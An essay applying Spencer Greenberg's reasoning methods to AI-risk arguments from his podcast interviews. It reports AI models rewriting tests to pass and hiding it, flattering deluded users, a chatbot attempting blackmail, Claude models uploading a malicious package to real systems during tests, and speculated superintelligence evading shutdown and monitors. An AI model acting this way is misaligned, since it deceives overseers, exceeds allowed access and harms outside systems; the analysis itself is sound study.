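# Spencer Greenberg's reasoning tools and how they apply to arguments about AI

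## Who Greenberg is and what he has said about AI

Spencer Greenberg is a mathematician and entrepreneur who designs tools to help people reason more clearly and make better decisions. He has a doctorate in applied mathematics from New York University, specialising in machine learning, according to Foresight Institute's short biography, *Spencer Greenberg*. He founded Spark Wave, which runs psychology research and builds products from it. He also founded Clearer Thinking, which Spark Wave launched. Clearer Thinking offers about 80 free digital tools on subjects such as forming habits and spotting faulty logic. Its weekly newsletter has more than 400,000 subscribers, according to its *Our Mission* page. It also runs Transparent Replications, which repeats recently published psychology studies.

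Greenberg also hosts the Clearer Thinking podcast. My Podcast Data's episode list for *Clearer Thinking with Spencer Greenberg* starts on 13 October 2020, and the show had passed 320 episodes by August 2026. It covers AI among many other subjects, including psychotherapy, politics, meditation and climate change.

Clearer Thinking publishes most of its own research without academic peer review. Greenberg defended this in Clearer Thinking's *What listeners think Spencer's wrong about* (2025), an episode in which his producer read him listeners' criticisms. He said that review takes an enormous amount of extra time and that reviewers have rarely improved his papers much. The team generally tries a new tool on 40 randomly chosen Americans and then on a group of regular users, and asks both groups for critiques. This is a sensible way to find out whether a tool is confusing, but it is weaker evidence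 that the tool makes anyone reason better. Showing that takes a controlled trial, like the one Greenberg says the team ran for its module on habits.

### The methods, and how odds work

Four of his methods bear on arguments about AI. A reader needs them in roughly this order:

1. Restate the argument: put the opposing case in its strongest form before judging it, which is known as steelmanning.
2. Weigh the evidence: ask how many times likelier an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false, a test Greenberg calls the Question of Evidence.
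3. Set a probability: put a number on the claim, and aim for calibration, so that of the claims given 80%, about 80% turn out true.
4. Check the studies: find out whether a result holds when someone repeats the work, and whether it supports the headline.

The order is practical. Someone who weighs evidence before pinning down the claim may well end up weighing it for a different claim.

The second and third steps use both probabilities and odds, which are two ways of writing the same judgement. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two converts odds to a probability, so odds of 2:1 give 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or about 67%. Odds are easier to use for weighing evidence because updating them takes only multiplication.

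Greenberg once claimed that few people who watched a video of Elon Musk at the 2025 presidential inauguration without having heard about it would call Musk's gesture a Nazi salute. A critic offered him ten-to-one odds that he was wrong, so Greenberg stood to lose $10 or win $100. Anyone offered such a bet should expect to profit on average if they think their chance of being right is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Greenberg showed the video to 25 people who had heard no recent news of Musk. The critic needed eight of them to mention a Nazi salute unprompted, and between four and seven did, depending on how generously one reads the answers. Greenberg won the $100, and agreed on Clearer Thinking that 25 people are too few to generalise from.

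### Some terms from AI

Most arguments about AI today concern language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Greenberg explained how developers train them in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in a huge quantity of writing. A lot of the model's intelligence seems to come from this stage, since predicting an essay or a chess game well requires learning something about essays and chess.

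A pure predictor makes a poor assistant, so developers add further steps. People write examples of good answers, and the model trains on them. People also compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one. A second algorithm learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its scores to adjust the original model. Finally, developers give the finished system standing instructions, called a system prompt. Soares also described a more recent stage, in which the model writes out long chains of reasoning about a problem, such as one in mathematics, and training reinforces the chains that reach the right answer.

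No programmer writes the model's behaviour line by line in this process. Soares describes AI systems as "grown rather than crafted", and his case for alarm starts from this.

*Superintelligence* means AI that greatly exceeds people at essentially every cognitive task. Greenberg asked Soares about the idea that it would arrive on a single day, when somebody switches it on. Soares replied that his argument doesn't depend on such a moment. He said that generality comes in degrees, and that he worries about the automation of the abilities that let people build a civilisation, such as scientific discovery and engineering.

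*Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Some writers distinguish it from control. In Clearer Thinking's *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined* (2023), Darren McKee, who wrote the book *Uncontrollable*, described alignment as whether an AI does what people want in the way they want, and control as whether people can stop it if it doesn't. Either can exist without the other. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, pointed out on Clearer Thinking in July 2025 that parents are aligned with their children without being under their control, while employees may disagree with a chief executive about many things and still follow orders.

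A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. It is separate from risk. As McKee observed, a person can expect highly capable AI within a few years and still doubt that it will do much harm in that time.

### The interviews, and who is speaking in them

Greenberg has discussed AI mainly in long conversations with guests. He spoke with Connor Leahy, then head of the alignment company Conjecture, in June 2023 for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), and with McKee that December. Kat Woods made suggestions for the public in Clearer Thinking's *Concrete actions anyone can take to help improve AI safety* (2024). That August, Greenberg and his producer discussed categories of AI risk in Clearer Thinking's *Bonus episode for supporters!* (2024). In 2025 he interviewed Gabriel Alfour for Clearer Thinking's *Is AI going to ruin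 everything?* (2025), followed by Aguirre and then Soares. Malo Bourgon, a colleague of Soares, discussed a possible treaty in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026).

Other episodes from 2026 deal with more everyday effects. Evan Ratliff talked about AI colleagues in Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), and Claire Boine talked about emotional attachment in Clearer Thinking's *Our relationship to chatbots* (2026). Play Podcasts' *Clearer Thinking with Spencer Greenberg* lists an April conversation with the economist Anton Korinek about jobs and the economy.

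Several of these guests want the world to slow or stop the development of more powerful AI, but inviting them doesn't show that Greenberg agrees. In Clearer Thinking's *Spencer's takeaways after 200 episodes* (2024), he explained that he chooses guests mainly by whether they have ideas worth discussing, and added, "It doesn't mean those ideas are correct." He also said that he would not bring someone on to promote an idea he considers harmful on balance, unless he meant to argue against it, so he presumably thinks the case for halting AI deserves a hearing.

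Greenberg's questions are also a poor guide to his beliefs. When interviewing Leahy, he said he would go through "common counter arguments", then raised objections he hears from newcomers, such as that people could simply turn a dangerous system off. He asked Soares a question from a member of the public, who wanted to know why anyone should take AI researchers' "hand-wavy" theories as seriously as climate models. He also restates a guest's argument and asks whether he has got the gist, which shows only that he follows the argument.

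It is sometimes hard to tell whether Greenberg is giving his own view. He twice suggested to Soares that developers were getting better at controlling their models. The first time, he attributed the thought to what "some people might say". The second time, he began with "You might think", but went on to say "there's no question that huge progress has been made in controlling these systems". That sounds like his own opinion, but it is part of an objection he was raising for his guest to answer, so it is safer to treat it as part of the question.

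This report uses three labels to show who is making each claim. *Greenberg's statement* means he asserts something as his own view. *A guest's statement* means a guest asserts it, even if Greenberg restates it sympathetically. *An application* means the report applies one of his methods to a claim about AI that he has not himself analyzed with that method, so he is not responsible for any mistakes there.

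### What Greenberg says on his own account

Greenberg's firmest statement on timelines, made to Soares, is that even people who expect superhuman AI to be a century away will find it hard to be confident that it won't arrive in 10 or 20 years. He said that AI has been getting smarter by any reasonable measure, and that this has continued as one technical approach replaced another. He also said that ten years earlier he would not have believed a system could be as general as ChatGPT without being much closer to superhuman intelligence overall. That kind of surprise gives a forecaster some reason to keep a wide range of dates open.

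Greenberg prefers to discuss the consequences of AI before its timeline. He told McKee that when people unfamiliar with the subject ask for his view, he asks them to imagine an AI that does a given job as well as 99% of the people who do it, and to say what would follow. He then asks whether such a system is 10, 100 or 1,000 years away. This order keeps disagreement about dates from taking over the discussion of consequences. He is also wary of precise forecasts. Analysts can model chip speeds or spending growth, he said, but the things that matter most about AI may be much harder to model.

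One danger he sees is that training can easily produce something other than what the trainer intended. He gave Soares the example of a developer who tells an AI to score as many points as possible in a racing game, expecting it to learn to race well. Instead, it goes round in circles exploiting a glitch. Greenberg said that most problems have many solutions and the one training produces may not be the intended one, so developers must take great care. He was thinking mostly of simple systems, such as those that play games. He asked Soares whether the problem gets worse with chatbots but didn't offer his own answer.

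He also rejects the popular reassurance that people can monitor an AI and switch it off if it misbehaves. He told McKee that this sounds reasonable to someone new to the subject but stops looking like a real solution after longer thought. One reason he gave is that a smart system's goals may give it an incentive to evade the people watching it.

He is equally willing to challenge people who are alarmed about AI. When Leahy said that researchers have "no idea" how neural networks work, Greenberg called it a bit of an exaggeration, and Leahy revised this to "basically no idea". They then discussed AutoGPT, an early program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 model in a loop to pursue a goal step by step. Greenberg thought it was only a matter of time before such a system did "something awful". But when Leahy described a thousand ruthless AI geniuses told to maximise money, Greenberg replied that there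 was "still a big gap between that and the end of the world", and that closing it seemed to require a vast increase in the system's power.

In 2023 Greenberg told McKee that transparency seemed good for a risky technology, but he doubted that disclosure rules and safety tests would prevent the creation of human-level general AI, or even reveal that it was about to happen. He worried that if systems jumped abruptly from reasonably intelligent to superintelligent, tests that had worked on earlier generations might stop working when they mattered most. McKee proposed making companies write down, before training, what they expect a model to be able to do, and allowing less leeway to those that guess badly.

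Greenberg said on Clearer Thinking in July 2025 that AI companies should watermark the text their models produce, a modest measure but the one he backs most plainly. In the version he described, the system uses a hidden rule to split the vocabulary into two new halves before choosing each word, then makes the words in one half slightly more likely. Anyone who knows the rule can check whether a text uses words from the favoured halves more often than chance would predict. A three-word answer provides almost no evidence, but confidence grows quickly with length.

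He conceded that a determined person could strip the watermark out, have a second AI reword the text, or switch to a company that doesn't use one. He replied that many people cheat only because it is effortless, and that a small risk of detection would put them off. That is plausible for students and job applicants. His claim that the technique works is weaker, because it rests partly on what someone involved told him about one company's unreleased system. The four developers he named, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, also exclude the Chinese makers of downloadable models, whose users could leave the watermark out.

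Greenberg told McKee that he also found it "disheartening" that people in the field had split into two teams, one focused on present harms and the other on human extinction, each feeling that the other was getting in its way. He said it gets worse once people start reading bad intentions into the other side.

None of this is an overall verdict on AI risk. Greenberg opened the Soares interview by asking whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, and later asked what should be done supposing "you're right about everything you said", but he did not say whether he thought Soares was right. He also gave no probability, although Soares cited other people's. According to Soares, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton publicly puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 10% or more and privately puts it nearer 50%, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a range of 5% to 25%. No estimate of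 Greenberg's own was found in his other AI interviews, though he may well have given one in his essays or on social media. No essay was found in which he applies all four of his methods to a single claim about AI.

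## Restating an argument about AI risk before judging it

In the July 2025 episode of Clearer Thinking on listeners' criticisms, Greenberg steelmanned each criticism, making the best case he could for it before giving his own view. One listener thought that food, sleep and exercise should come before tools for clear thinking. Greenberg agreed that these things matter and added that people often learn an abstract concept and never use it. The added point made the criticism harder to answer, while a paraphrase would have kept its gaps.

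Steelmanning also differs from passing what the economist Bryan Caplan called an Ideological Turing Test. *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* explains that passing the test means presenting someone's view as persuasively as they could themselves. The strongest version of an argument may not be the one its supporters believe. *Steelman solitaire*, a blog post about a technique that Greenberg named, gives the example of organic food. A good argument for buying it might be that one company's monopoly on food is dangerous, but many buyers assume that natural things are better.

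Soares's argument can also be misstated. The easiest version to defend is that AI has a small chance of killing everyone, and that even a small chance deserves attention. Soares told Greenberg that this is a big misconception about his view. He thinks that building superintelligence soon, with anything like present methods, would be "a death sentence". Someone who accepts or refutes the small-chance version hasn't yet addressed his view.

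### The procedure

These six steps combine what Greenberg does in interviews with the technique in *Steelman solitaire*:

1. Restate the argument in its strongest form.
2. Ask the person who holds it whether the restatement is right, and correct it.
3. Split the argument into premises, the separate claims that its conclusion depends on.
4. Put the best objection to each premise.
5. Record the reply, also in its strongest form.
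6. Note what nobody answered.

For the third step, a commenter on *in favor of steelmanning* gives a helpful definition of steelmanning as finding the assumptions that would make a conclusion valid. For the fifth, *Steelman solitaire* recommends writing the argument as an outline, nesting each counter-argument under the point it answers, and marking points off as they are resolved.

Greenberg's Belief Challenger, a free tool that walks people through questioning their own views, inspired that technique. Clearer Thinking (2015) reported that, of the hundreds of people in its studies, 82% said the tool helped them reconsider their convictions carefully and 76% said it made their beliefs more accurate. Both figures are self-reported.

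### Soares's argument, premise by premise

In the October 2025 interview on Clearer Thinking, Greenberg asked Soares for the basic argument, then restated it and asked whether he had the gist right. His version was that people are creating things with minds, and that if those things lack good intentions and are very powerful, they might do great harm, such as killing us.

Soares accepted the restatement but corrected it. He said an AI needn't be hostile to be dangerous. If it doesn't care about people at all and uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". His correction replaced bad intentions with indifference, and "might" with something much closer to "will". He later said that many people wrongly think a machine has to be conscious to be dangerous, so "minds" here should mean only that the systems pursue goals.

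The corrected argument has five premises:

1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, so they don't choose the systems' drives.
2. Good behaviour in training need not survive an increase in capability.
3. AI will come to far exceed people.
4. More resources help with almost any goal, so a powerful AI will gather them.
5. People then die as a side effect and can't stop it.

This division and the verdicts below are applications of Greenberg's tools. Greenberg raises the objections and Soares replies, unless otherwise noted.

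Soares uses "drive" loosely, to mean any mechanism inside a system that keeps pushing its behaviour in one direction. One of his examples is a legal brief full of invented cases. A model trained to predict text produces something that looks like a lawyer's brief, and a brief with made-up cases looks more like one than "I don't know" does. The model may still invent cases when users tell it not to make anything up.

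Greenberg objected that developers add several layers of training and instructions after this stage to produce a helpful assistant. Soares replied that trying to produce one doesn't mean succeeding, and pointed to chatbots that have encouraged psychotic users in their delusions. When asked what to do in such a case, the same chatbots recommend telling the person to get some sleep. Greenberg then suggested a simpler explanation, that the chatbots are just doing what they were rewarded for in training, pleasing the user. Soares accepted that the distinction is blurry, since a thumbs-up can reward either helping people or flattering them.

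Soares's reply works against the claim that these layers give developers precise control, but it doesn't show that the resulting drives are far from what developers wanted. A chatbot that helps most people but flatters too much is very different from one that is indifferent to human life.

He also argued that retraining a flawed model tends to produce a different set of strange drives. His evidence was the chatbot Grok, which called itself MechaHitler after what he described as an attempt to retrain it to be less "woke". This is a poor example because Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, blamed instructions it had given the chatbot and said the underlying model was not the cause.

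Soares argues that an AI can behave well in training even if what it pursues differs slightly from what training rewards. He says this mismatch can stay hidden until the AI is capable enough to create new options for itself, and he draws an analogy with evolution. Early humans liked sweet and fatty food, and in their surroundings this led them to eat well. Their descendants had the same tastes but invented unhealthy foods such as Oreos. An observer of early humans would have seen little sign of this problem beyond a fondness for honeycomb.

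The AI researcher Quintin Pope published a strong criticism of this kind of analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Evolution selects genes, which set up the brain's reward system and its way of learning, and each person then learns from experience. Training adjusts the model itself, so it is more like a person's upbringing than like evolution. On this view, people love Oreos because they grew up with them and learned to like them, not because gaining more power brought out appetites that were hidden in early humans.

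Soares acknowledged to Greenberg that natural selection and AI training are different processes, though he thinks they are similar enough for the comparison to be relevant. Pope's criticism doesn't refute the premise, which is only that good behaviour *need not* last. But a "death sentence" requires good behaviour to be very unlikely to last, and if Pope is right, evolution is weak evidence for that.

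**AI that far exceeds people.** Soares doesn't assume that today's language models will reach this level. He thinks AI advances in leaps and that another leap may be needed. He also doesn't rely on an AI improving itself in a runaway loop, which he called plausible but not central. His claim is about what happens *if* anyone builds superintelligence. If progress flattens out, a common view that Greenberg raised, a long delay would make the claim less urgent but not false.

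Greenberg illustrated the premise about resources with an AI told to answer a scientific question. The AI might realise that it needs money and equipment to run studies, and start collecting them although nobody asked it to. Researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the way very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. Soares said this idea was central to his argument.

Greenberg objected that people often decide they have enough. He asked why an AI wouldn't do the same, or simply leave, as the AIs do at the end of the film *Her*. Soares had three answers:

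- People who have had enough of one thing move on to another. Someone who cuts back on a career may do it to spend more time with family.
- People seem unambitious partly because they can't reshape the world. Offered a genie, most would have wishes.
- Companies could build a lazy AI, but it wouldn't be profitable. Chatbots have sometimes declined to do a task because they didn't feel like it, Soares said, and that "gets trained out of them real quick".

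The family example doesn't help Soares much, because a person who works less to be at home usually wants fewer resources. The genie example is better, though many people would wish for things that are good for others, such as world peace, which Soares mentioned.

His point about profit is the strongest, since companies clearly want systems that persist. But a customer wants an AI that finishes the job and stops, not one that keeps spending money without limit. The point is also in some tension with his first premise. If developers can quickly train laziness out of a model, then training does shape at least one of its drives. Soares could plausibly reply that effort is much easier to measure and reward than concern for people, so the objection weakens the premise but doesn't refute it. He didn't address the possibility that an AI would leave.

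Soares argued that AI could kill people as a side effect, the way builders putting up a skyscraper kill ants without malice. Greenberg asked whether an AI that had been through so much training would care about human values at least partly. Soares answered that people cared about wolves a little, and bred them into dogs to suit themselves better. An AI that partly cared about us might remake us in a similar way. That is disturbing, but it isn't extinction, since there are still plenty of both dogs and wolves. The objection leaves Soares with a good case that people would lose control of their future and a weaker one that everyone would die.

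Greenberg also asked why people couldn't just unplug a dangerous AI. Soares first pointed out that a journalist whom Microsoft's Bing chatbot had tried to blackmail had no way to switch it off. This proves little, because Microsoft could have done so. Soares conceded that governments could install off switches in every data centre, and said that this would make the world safer. His main reply was that a superintelligent system would anticipate a shutdown, recognise tests, hide its intentions, and copy itself to computers that nobody was watching.

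This shows that unplugging isn't a complete answer if the system is superintelligent. It applies less to the weaker systems that would come first. Soares's example of concealment is Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model that rewrote programming tests so that its code would pass. When users objected, it apologised and did the same thing again, hiding it better. But people noticed, so developers may get warnings they can act on. Soares expects them to ignore or hide such warnings, which is a prediction about companies and governments as much as about AI.

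### Why would intelligence bring power?

When Greenberg interviewed Malo Bourgon on Clearer Thinking in May 2026, he raised a different objection, which bears on the third and fifth premises. He asked why greater intelligence should get an AI very far, given that the smartest people don't run the world and power often goes to people who are persuasive or good at getting attention.

Bourgon replied that he counts persuasion as one of the abilities a superintelligence would have. He said that charm and mathematical talent may be unrelated in people but needn't be in AI.

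Greenberg then gave an explanation from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities. People who do well on one kind of thinking test, such as mathematics, tend to do better than average on others, such as spelling and memory. Yet they aren't necessarily the best marketers or the most charismatic people. With AI, though, developers can apply the same general learning methods to any task for which they have enough data, so learning to persuade may be much like learning to solve IQ problems.

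This is a good answer to the objection as he put it. The correlations describe how abilities vary between people, so they don't show that a machine trained for two abilities can't have both.

The same reasoning also limits what anyone can conclude from AI's successes. If abilities needn't go together in AI as they do in people, a system's brilliance at mathematics is weak evidence that it can persuade. Greenberg made the related point to Soares that ChatGPT was superhuman at some tasks but failed at others that a 14-year-old can do.

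Training data is another difficulty, because a computer can check a mathematical answer at once, while finding out whether an argument changed someone's vote is slow and expensive. But chatbot companies collect reactions from huge numbers of users, and models' tendency to flatter users suggests that they can learn from those reactions how to please people.

Neither Bourgon nor Greenberg directly answered a stronger version of the objection, which is that people often hold power because of an office, a fortune or an army, and not because of any skill. A president's adviser can be brilliant and still not have the president's power. Bourgon did suggest that an AI might get around this by developing technology that gave its controller a decisive advantage, and Greenberg compared the result to guns against swords. That may be right, but the psychometric argument doesn't support this claim about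 what the technology could do.

### How the method can mislead

A courteous restatement can be mistaken for agreement. The notes to Clearer Thinking's *Our 100th episode!* (2022) include the question of whether someone can be both agreeable and sceptical in conversation, and Greenberg's interviews show why this is hard. He ended his exchange with Soares about unplugging an AI by saying that this idea assumes the AI isn't predicting a shutdown or trying to prevent one, and Soares replied, "That's right." Greenberg sounds here as if he has given up the unplugging objection, and he does reject it, but only his conversation with McKee shows that. Anyone taking notes on such an interview should write the restatement and the interviewer's verdict on separate lines, and leave the verdict blank if the interviewer never gives one.

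Steelmanning only one side also biases the result. Soares came with answers he had prepared for a book, while many of Greenberg's objections were short versions of what the public says. Greenberg pressed him on training, but on the question of "enough" he moved on after one reply. Nobody mentioned that most customers want an AI that stops.

The writer Noah Smith argues in *Against steelmanning* that the practice is usually a bad idea. He had refused to join a series presenting the strongest version of Donald Trump's ideas. The woman who approached him thought critics would be more persuasive if they first showed good faith. She may be right, but a person can steelman to be persuasive without ever considering that the other side might be right.

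The choice of guests matters for the same reason. Leahy, McKee, Aguirre, Soares and Bourgon all worry about catastrophe, while Korinek and Ratliff came on to talk about work. None of the episode titles that Play Podcasts lists for January to mid-May 2026 suggests a reply to the extinction argument. Those months are a small part of the show's run, so Greenberg may well have interviewed a sceptic at another time.

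### AI as a normal technology

A balanced series would need someone to argue the position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its effects will probably unfold over decades. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

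Narayanan and Kapoor's case starts with the delay between inventing something and using it. Developers have to turn new methods into products, and organisations then have to change how they work before they benefit. This process is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. A system may be very capable and still control nothing, because people decide what it has access to.

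Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore accept much of Soares's first premise. Even if developers can't be sure what a model will do, they can restrict its access, monitor it and build in fail-safes, as engineers do with other unreliable components. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that people will trust a system with major tasks only after it has worked reliably on minor ones.

Soares has a strong reply to that last point. He asked Greenberg to imagine testing a would-be dictator by putting him in charge of a small village for a week. Good behavior that week would reveal very little about what he would do with an army, because a benevolent man and a patient tyrant would both behave well. Narayanan and Kapoor's best response is that the restrictions stay in place after the trial, so they don't rely on the trial alone. The remaining disagreement is about whether those restrictions would hold against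 a system much better at planning than the people who set them, and whether competing companies would keep them.

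## Weighing evidence and setting a probability

Breaking Soares's argument into premises helps people find where they disagree, but it doesn't help them decide how much a new observation should change their beliefs. For that, they can use Greenberg's Question of Evidence: how many times more likely is the observation if the hypothesis is true than if it is false? The answer is called the Bayes factor. A factor above 1 supports the hypothesis, a factor below 1 counts against it, and a factor of exactly 1 is no evidence either way. In the interview *How much should you change your beliefs based on new evidence?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Greenberg called a factor of 3 moderate evidence and a factor of 30 really strong evidence.

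Updating means multiplying the prior odds (the odds before the observation) by the Bayes factor. In *How to sort evidence from B.S*, Greenberg and M. give the example of someone who starts at 2:1 in favour of a hypothesis, or about 67%, and then sees something three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Multiplying 2:1 by three gives new odds of 6:1, or about 86%.

People often ask instead whether an observation is consistent with their view. Greenberg and M. imagine a poker player, Molly, who may be cheating. Wearing a watch is consistent with cheating, but she is just as likely to wear one if she is honest, so the factor is 1 and the watch is not evidence either way. A card on the floor beside her might have a factor of 10, meaning it is ten times as likely to be there if she is cheating as if she is honest. Asking "can I still explain this if I'm right?" is no better,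 because people can usually explain away evidence against their view.

### Does better behaviour count as good news?

In the October 2025 interview on Clearer Thinking, Greenberg asked Soares whether the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-5 should give people hope. The models still do bizarre things at times, but they behave much better than they did. Soares replied that developers may be learning to make AIs care about the right things, or the AIs may care about strange things that happen to overlap with the right ones during training. He said both theories predict better behaviour, so the improvement is "not evidence either way".

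This holds only if both theories make the improvement equally likely. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from Greenberg or Soares. If the chance of seeing this much improvement is 90% under each theory, the factor is 1 and Soares is right. If it is 90% under the hopeful theory and 60% under the other, the factor is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. Someone who started at even odds would then give the hopeful theory a 60% probability.

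There is some reason to think the likelihoods differ. Soares also says that developers have very little ability to fix behaviour they dislike, and that retraining tends to swap one set of strange drives for another. If so, steady improvement over several generations is a little surprising. He has a fair reply, which is that a company training an AI to look helpful will probably get one that looks helpful, whatever is going on inside. So the factor is probably small, but it is too strong to call the improvement "not evidence either way".

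Soares said the useful cases are those where the theories make different predictions, such as a chatbot encouraging someone's delusions. Suppose one such case is half as likely under the hopeful theory as under the other. Multiplying the hopeful theory's odds of 1.5:1 by 0.5 gives 0.75:1, which lowers its probability from 60% to 43%.

Each new factor has to reflect what the person already knows. Halving the odds for each of four bad news stories would cut the 60% to about 9%. But if a single flaw in training caused all four, anyone who knows about the first should expect the other three under either theory, so those three add almost no evidence. The same applies to good news, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 came from one company using related methods.

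Nobody measured the 0.9 or the 0.6, but Greenberg and M. argue that the numbers needn't be precise, "just reasonable", and that rough estimates still keep people from overreacting to weak evidence or underreacting to strong evidence. For example, if the 0.6 could be anything from 0.45 to 0.9, the factor lies between 1 and 2, and a 50% probability rises to 67% at most. Treating polite chatbots as near-proof of success would be an overreaction anywhere in that range.

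Priors are harder to set. Evidence with a factor of 1.5 moves a person who starts at 10% to 14%, and one who starts at 90% to 93%, so two people can agree about the evidence and still disagree widely about the conclusion. Wiblin and Harris suggest getting a prior from a reference class, a set of similar cases. A listener who enjoyed eight of the last ten episodes of a podcast might start at 80% for enjoying the next one. When the question is how dangerous superintelligence would be, the answer depends mostly on which class is chosen. Past technologies that people feared would end the world suggest a low prior, while the fate of many animals that met a more capable species suggests a high one.

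Soares's two theories may also leave something out. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways for humanity to survive:

- The science proves too hard.
- Governments ban the dangerous research.
- Powerful AIs have goals that don't lead them to destroy us.
- People reliably detect and disable the AIs that would.

The last of these could save us even if Soares is right about strange drives.

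Splitting the question up this way also shows how much the answer depends on whether the failures are independent. If they are, and each of the four has an even chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is about 6%. If one cause, such as a race between countries, tends to make them all fail together, the chance could be as high as 50%.

### The September 2026 incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

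In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Its evidence was that the models repeatedly wrote this in their reasoning. In September, it withdrew that explanation as too strong. The Question of Evidence shows why it was too strong, since a model would write this if it had made an honest mistake, but also if its reasoning was biased towards carrying on.

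The company then looked for a test where the two explanations would lead to different results. It reran Mythos 5 from the moment before it committed to the upload, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. This result is much less likely if the model had simply been mistaken. Complete indifference doesn't fit well either, because the model never uploaded the package by its original route when the output included an explicit line that the target was live on the public internet. In 22% of those runs, though, it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

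On Greenberg's question about progress, the incidents count against the hopeful theory, since the models did serious things that nobody wanted. But Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued any goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did. A system with alien aims might behave like that, and so might one far too eager to finish its task, so a factor of around 0.5 seems more reasonable than 0.05. Applying that factor four times would be a mistake, because the same outside partner built all four tests and the same kind of error exposed them to the internet.

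Anthropic also ran newer models through a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing about 30% of the time. This drop fits Greenberg's hopeful trend, but the same difficulty applies. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result is weaker evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

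### Are AI leaders' warnings only marketing?

In the May 2026 interview on Clearer Thinking, Greenberg asked Bourgon about the common accusation that AI companies talk about superintelligence as "a marketing gimmick", because frightening technology sounds powerful and attracts investors. Bourgon was unconvinced, and asked whether anyone else in history had promoted a product by saying it might cause human extinction. Greenberg added that such talk is likely to alarm regulators, which a business wouldn't normally want.

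Both points are about how likely the warnings would be if marketing were the only motive. The comparison also depends on how likely a sincere leader would be to give them, which is far from certain. Soares told Greenberg that many people in the field worry in private but don't want to sound alarmist. Suppose a sincere leader has a 60% chance of warning the public and a leader interested only in hype has a 20% chance. A warning is then three times as likely from the sincere leader, which makes it moderate evidence of sincerity.

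A leader may also believe the warning and notice that it impresses investors. That leader has two reasons to speak, and so is probably more likely to speak than someone with only one. The warnings are therefore decent evidence against "only marketing" but very little against "partly marketing".

Bourgon's best evidence is his claim that practically all of these leaders were taking the dangers seriously before they ran their present companies. A person with no product to sell has much less reason to invent a danger, so early warnings deserve a higher factor than recent ones.

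His other evidence is weaker. He said the companies seem to be lobbying hard against regulation, even when they sound in favour of it. Sincere leaders might do that for fear of falling behind rivals, but leaders who don't believe their own warnings would be at least as likely to do it. He also said that some leaders now mention the biggest risks less often, and attributed this to commercial pressure. He may be right, but this is the "can I still explain this?" mistake, because if mentioning the risks is evidence of sincerity, mentioning them less often must be at least slight evidence against it.

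The accusation also implies that leaders exaggerate how fast AI is improving. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found company leaders only a little too optimistic. A reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have predicted progress fairly well. This is evidence against hype about capabilities, but it is little evidence about danger, because leaders can be sincere about the danger and still be wrong.

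### Calibration

Someone can weigh each piece of evidence sensibly and still be too sure of the result. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability they give. *How to make better predictions* (Muir, 2019) says that most people are overconfident and suggests that beginners lower their first gut estimate by perhaps 5% to 15%.

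Clearer Thinking's Calibrate Your Judgment tool, which the Open Philanthropy Project commissioned, lets people practise on thousands of questions with known answers. Greenberg (2018) explains how it works in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*. Users answer questions on subjects such as trivia, simple maths and politics, say how confident they are, and immediately get a score. They can also see a calibration curve, which plots how often they were right at each level of confidence.

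The Brier score is a common way to grade such forecasts. Count an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, take the gap between that and the stated probability, square it, and average the results. Lower is better. Suppose a person makes ten forecasts and six come true:

| Probability given to each | Error on the six that came true | Error on the four that didn't | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
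| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Greenberg's formula adds up the errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles the scores without changing the ranking.

A forecaster who believes 60% gets the best average score by saying 60%, so exaggerating confidence doesn't help. But 0.24 is not a good score, since saying 50% every time would score 0.25. The 60% forecaster is perfectly calibrated on these ten predictions but can't tell which six will come true.

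Greenberg's tool uses different scores because users expect more points to mean a better answer. He also rejected the standard version of another popular method, the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty for being completely certain and wrong. He worried that huge losses would make people afraid to be confident at all.

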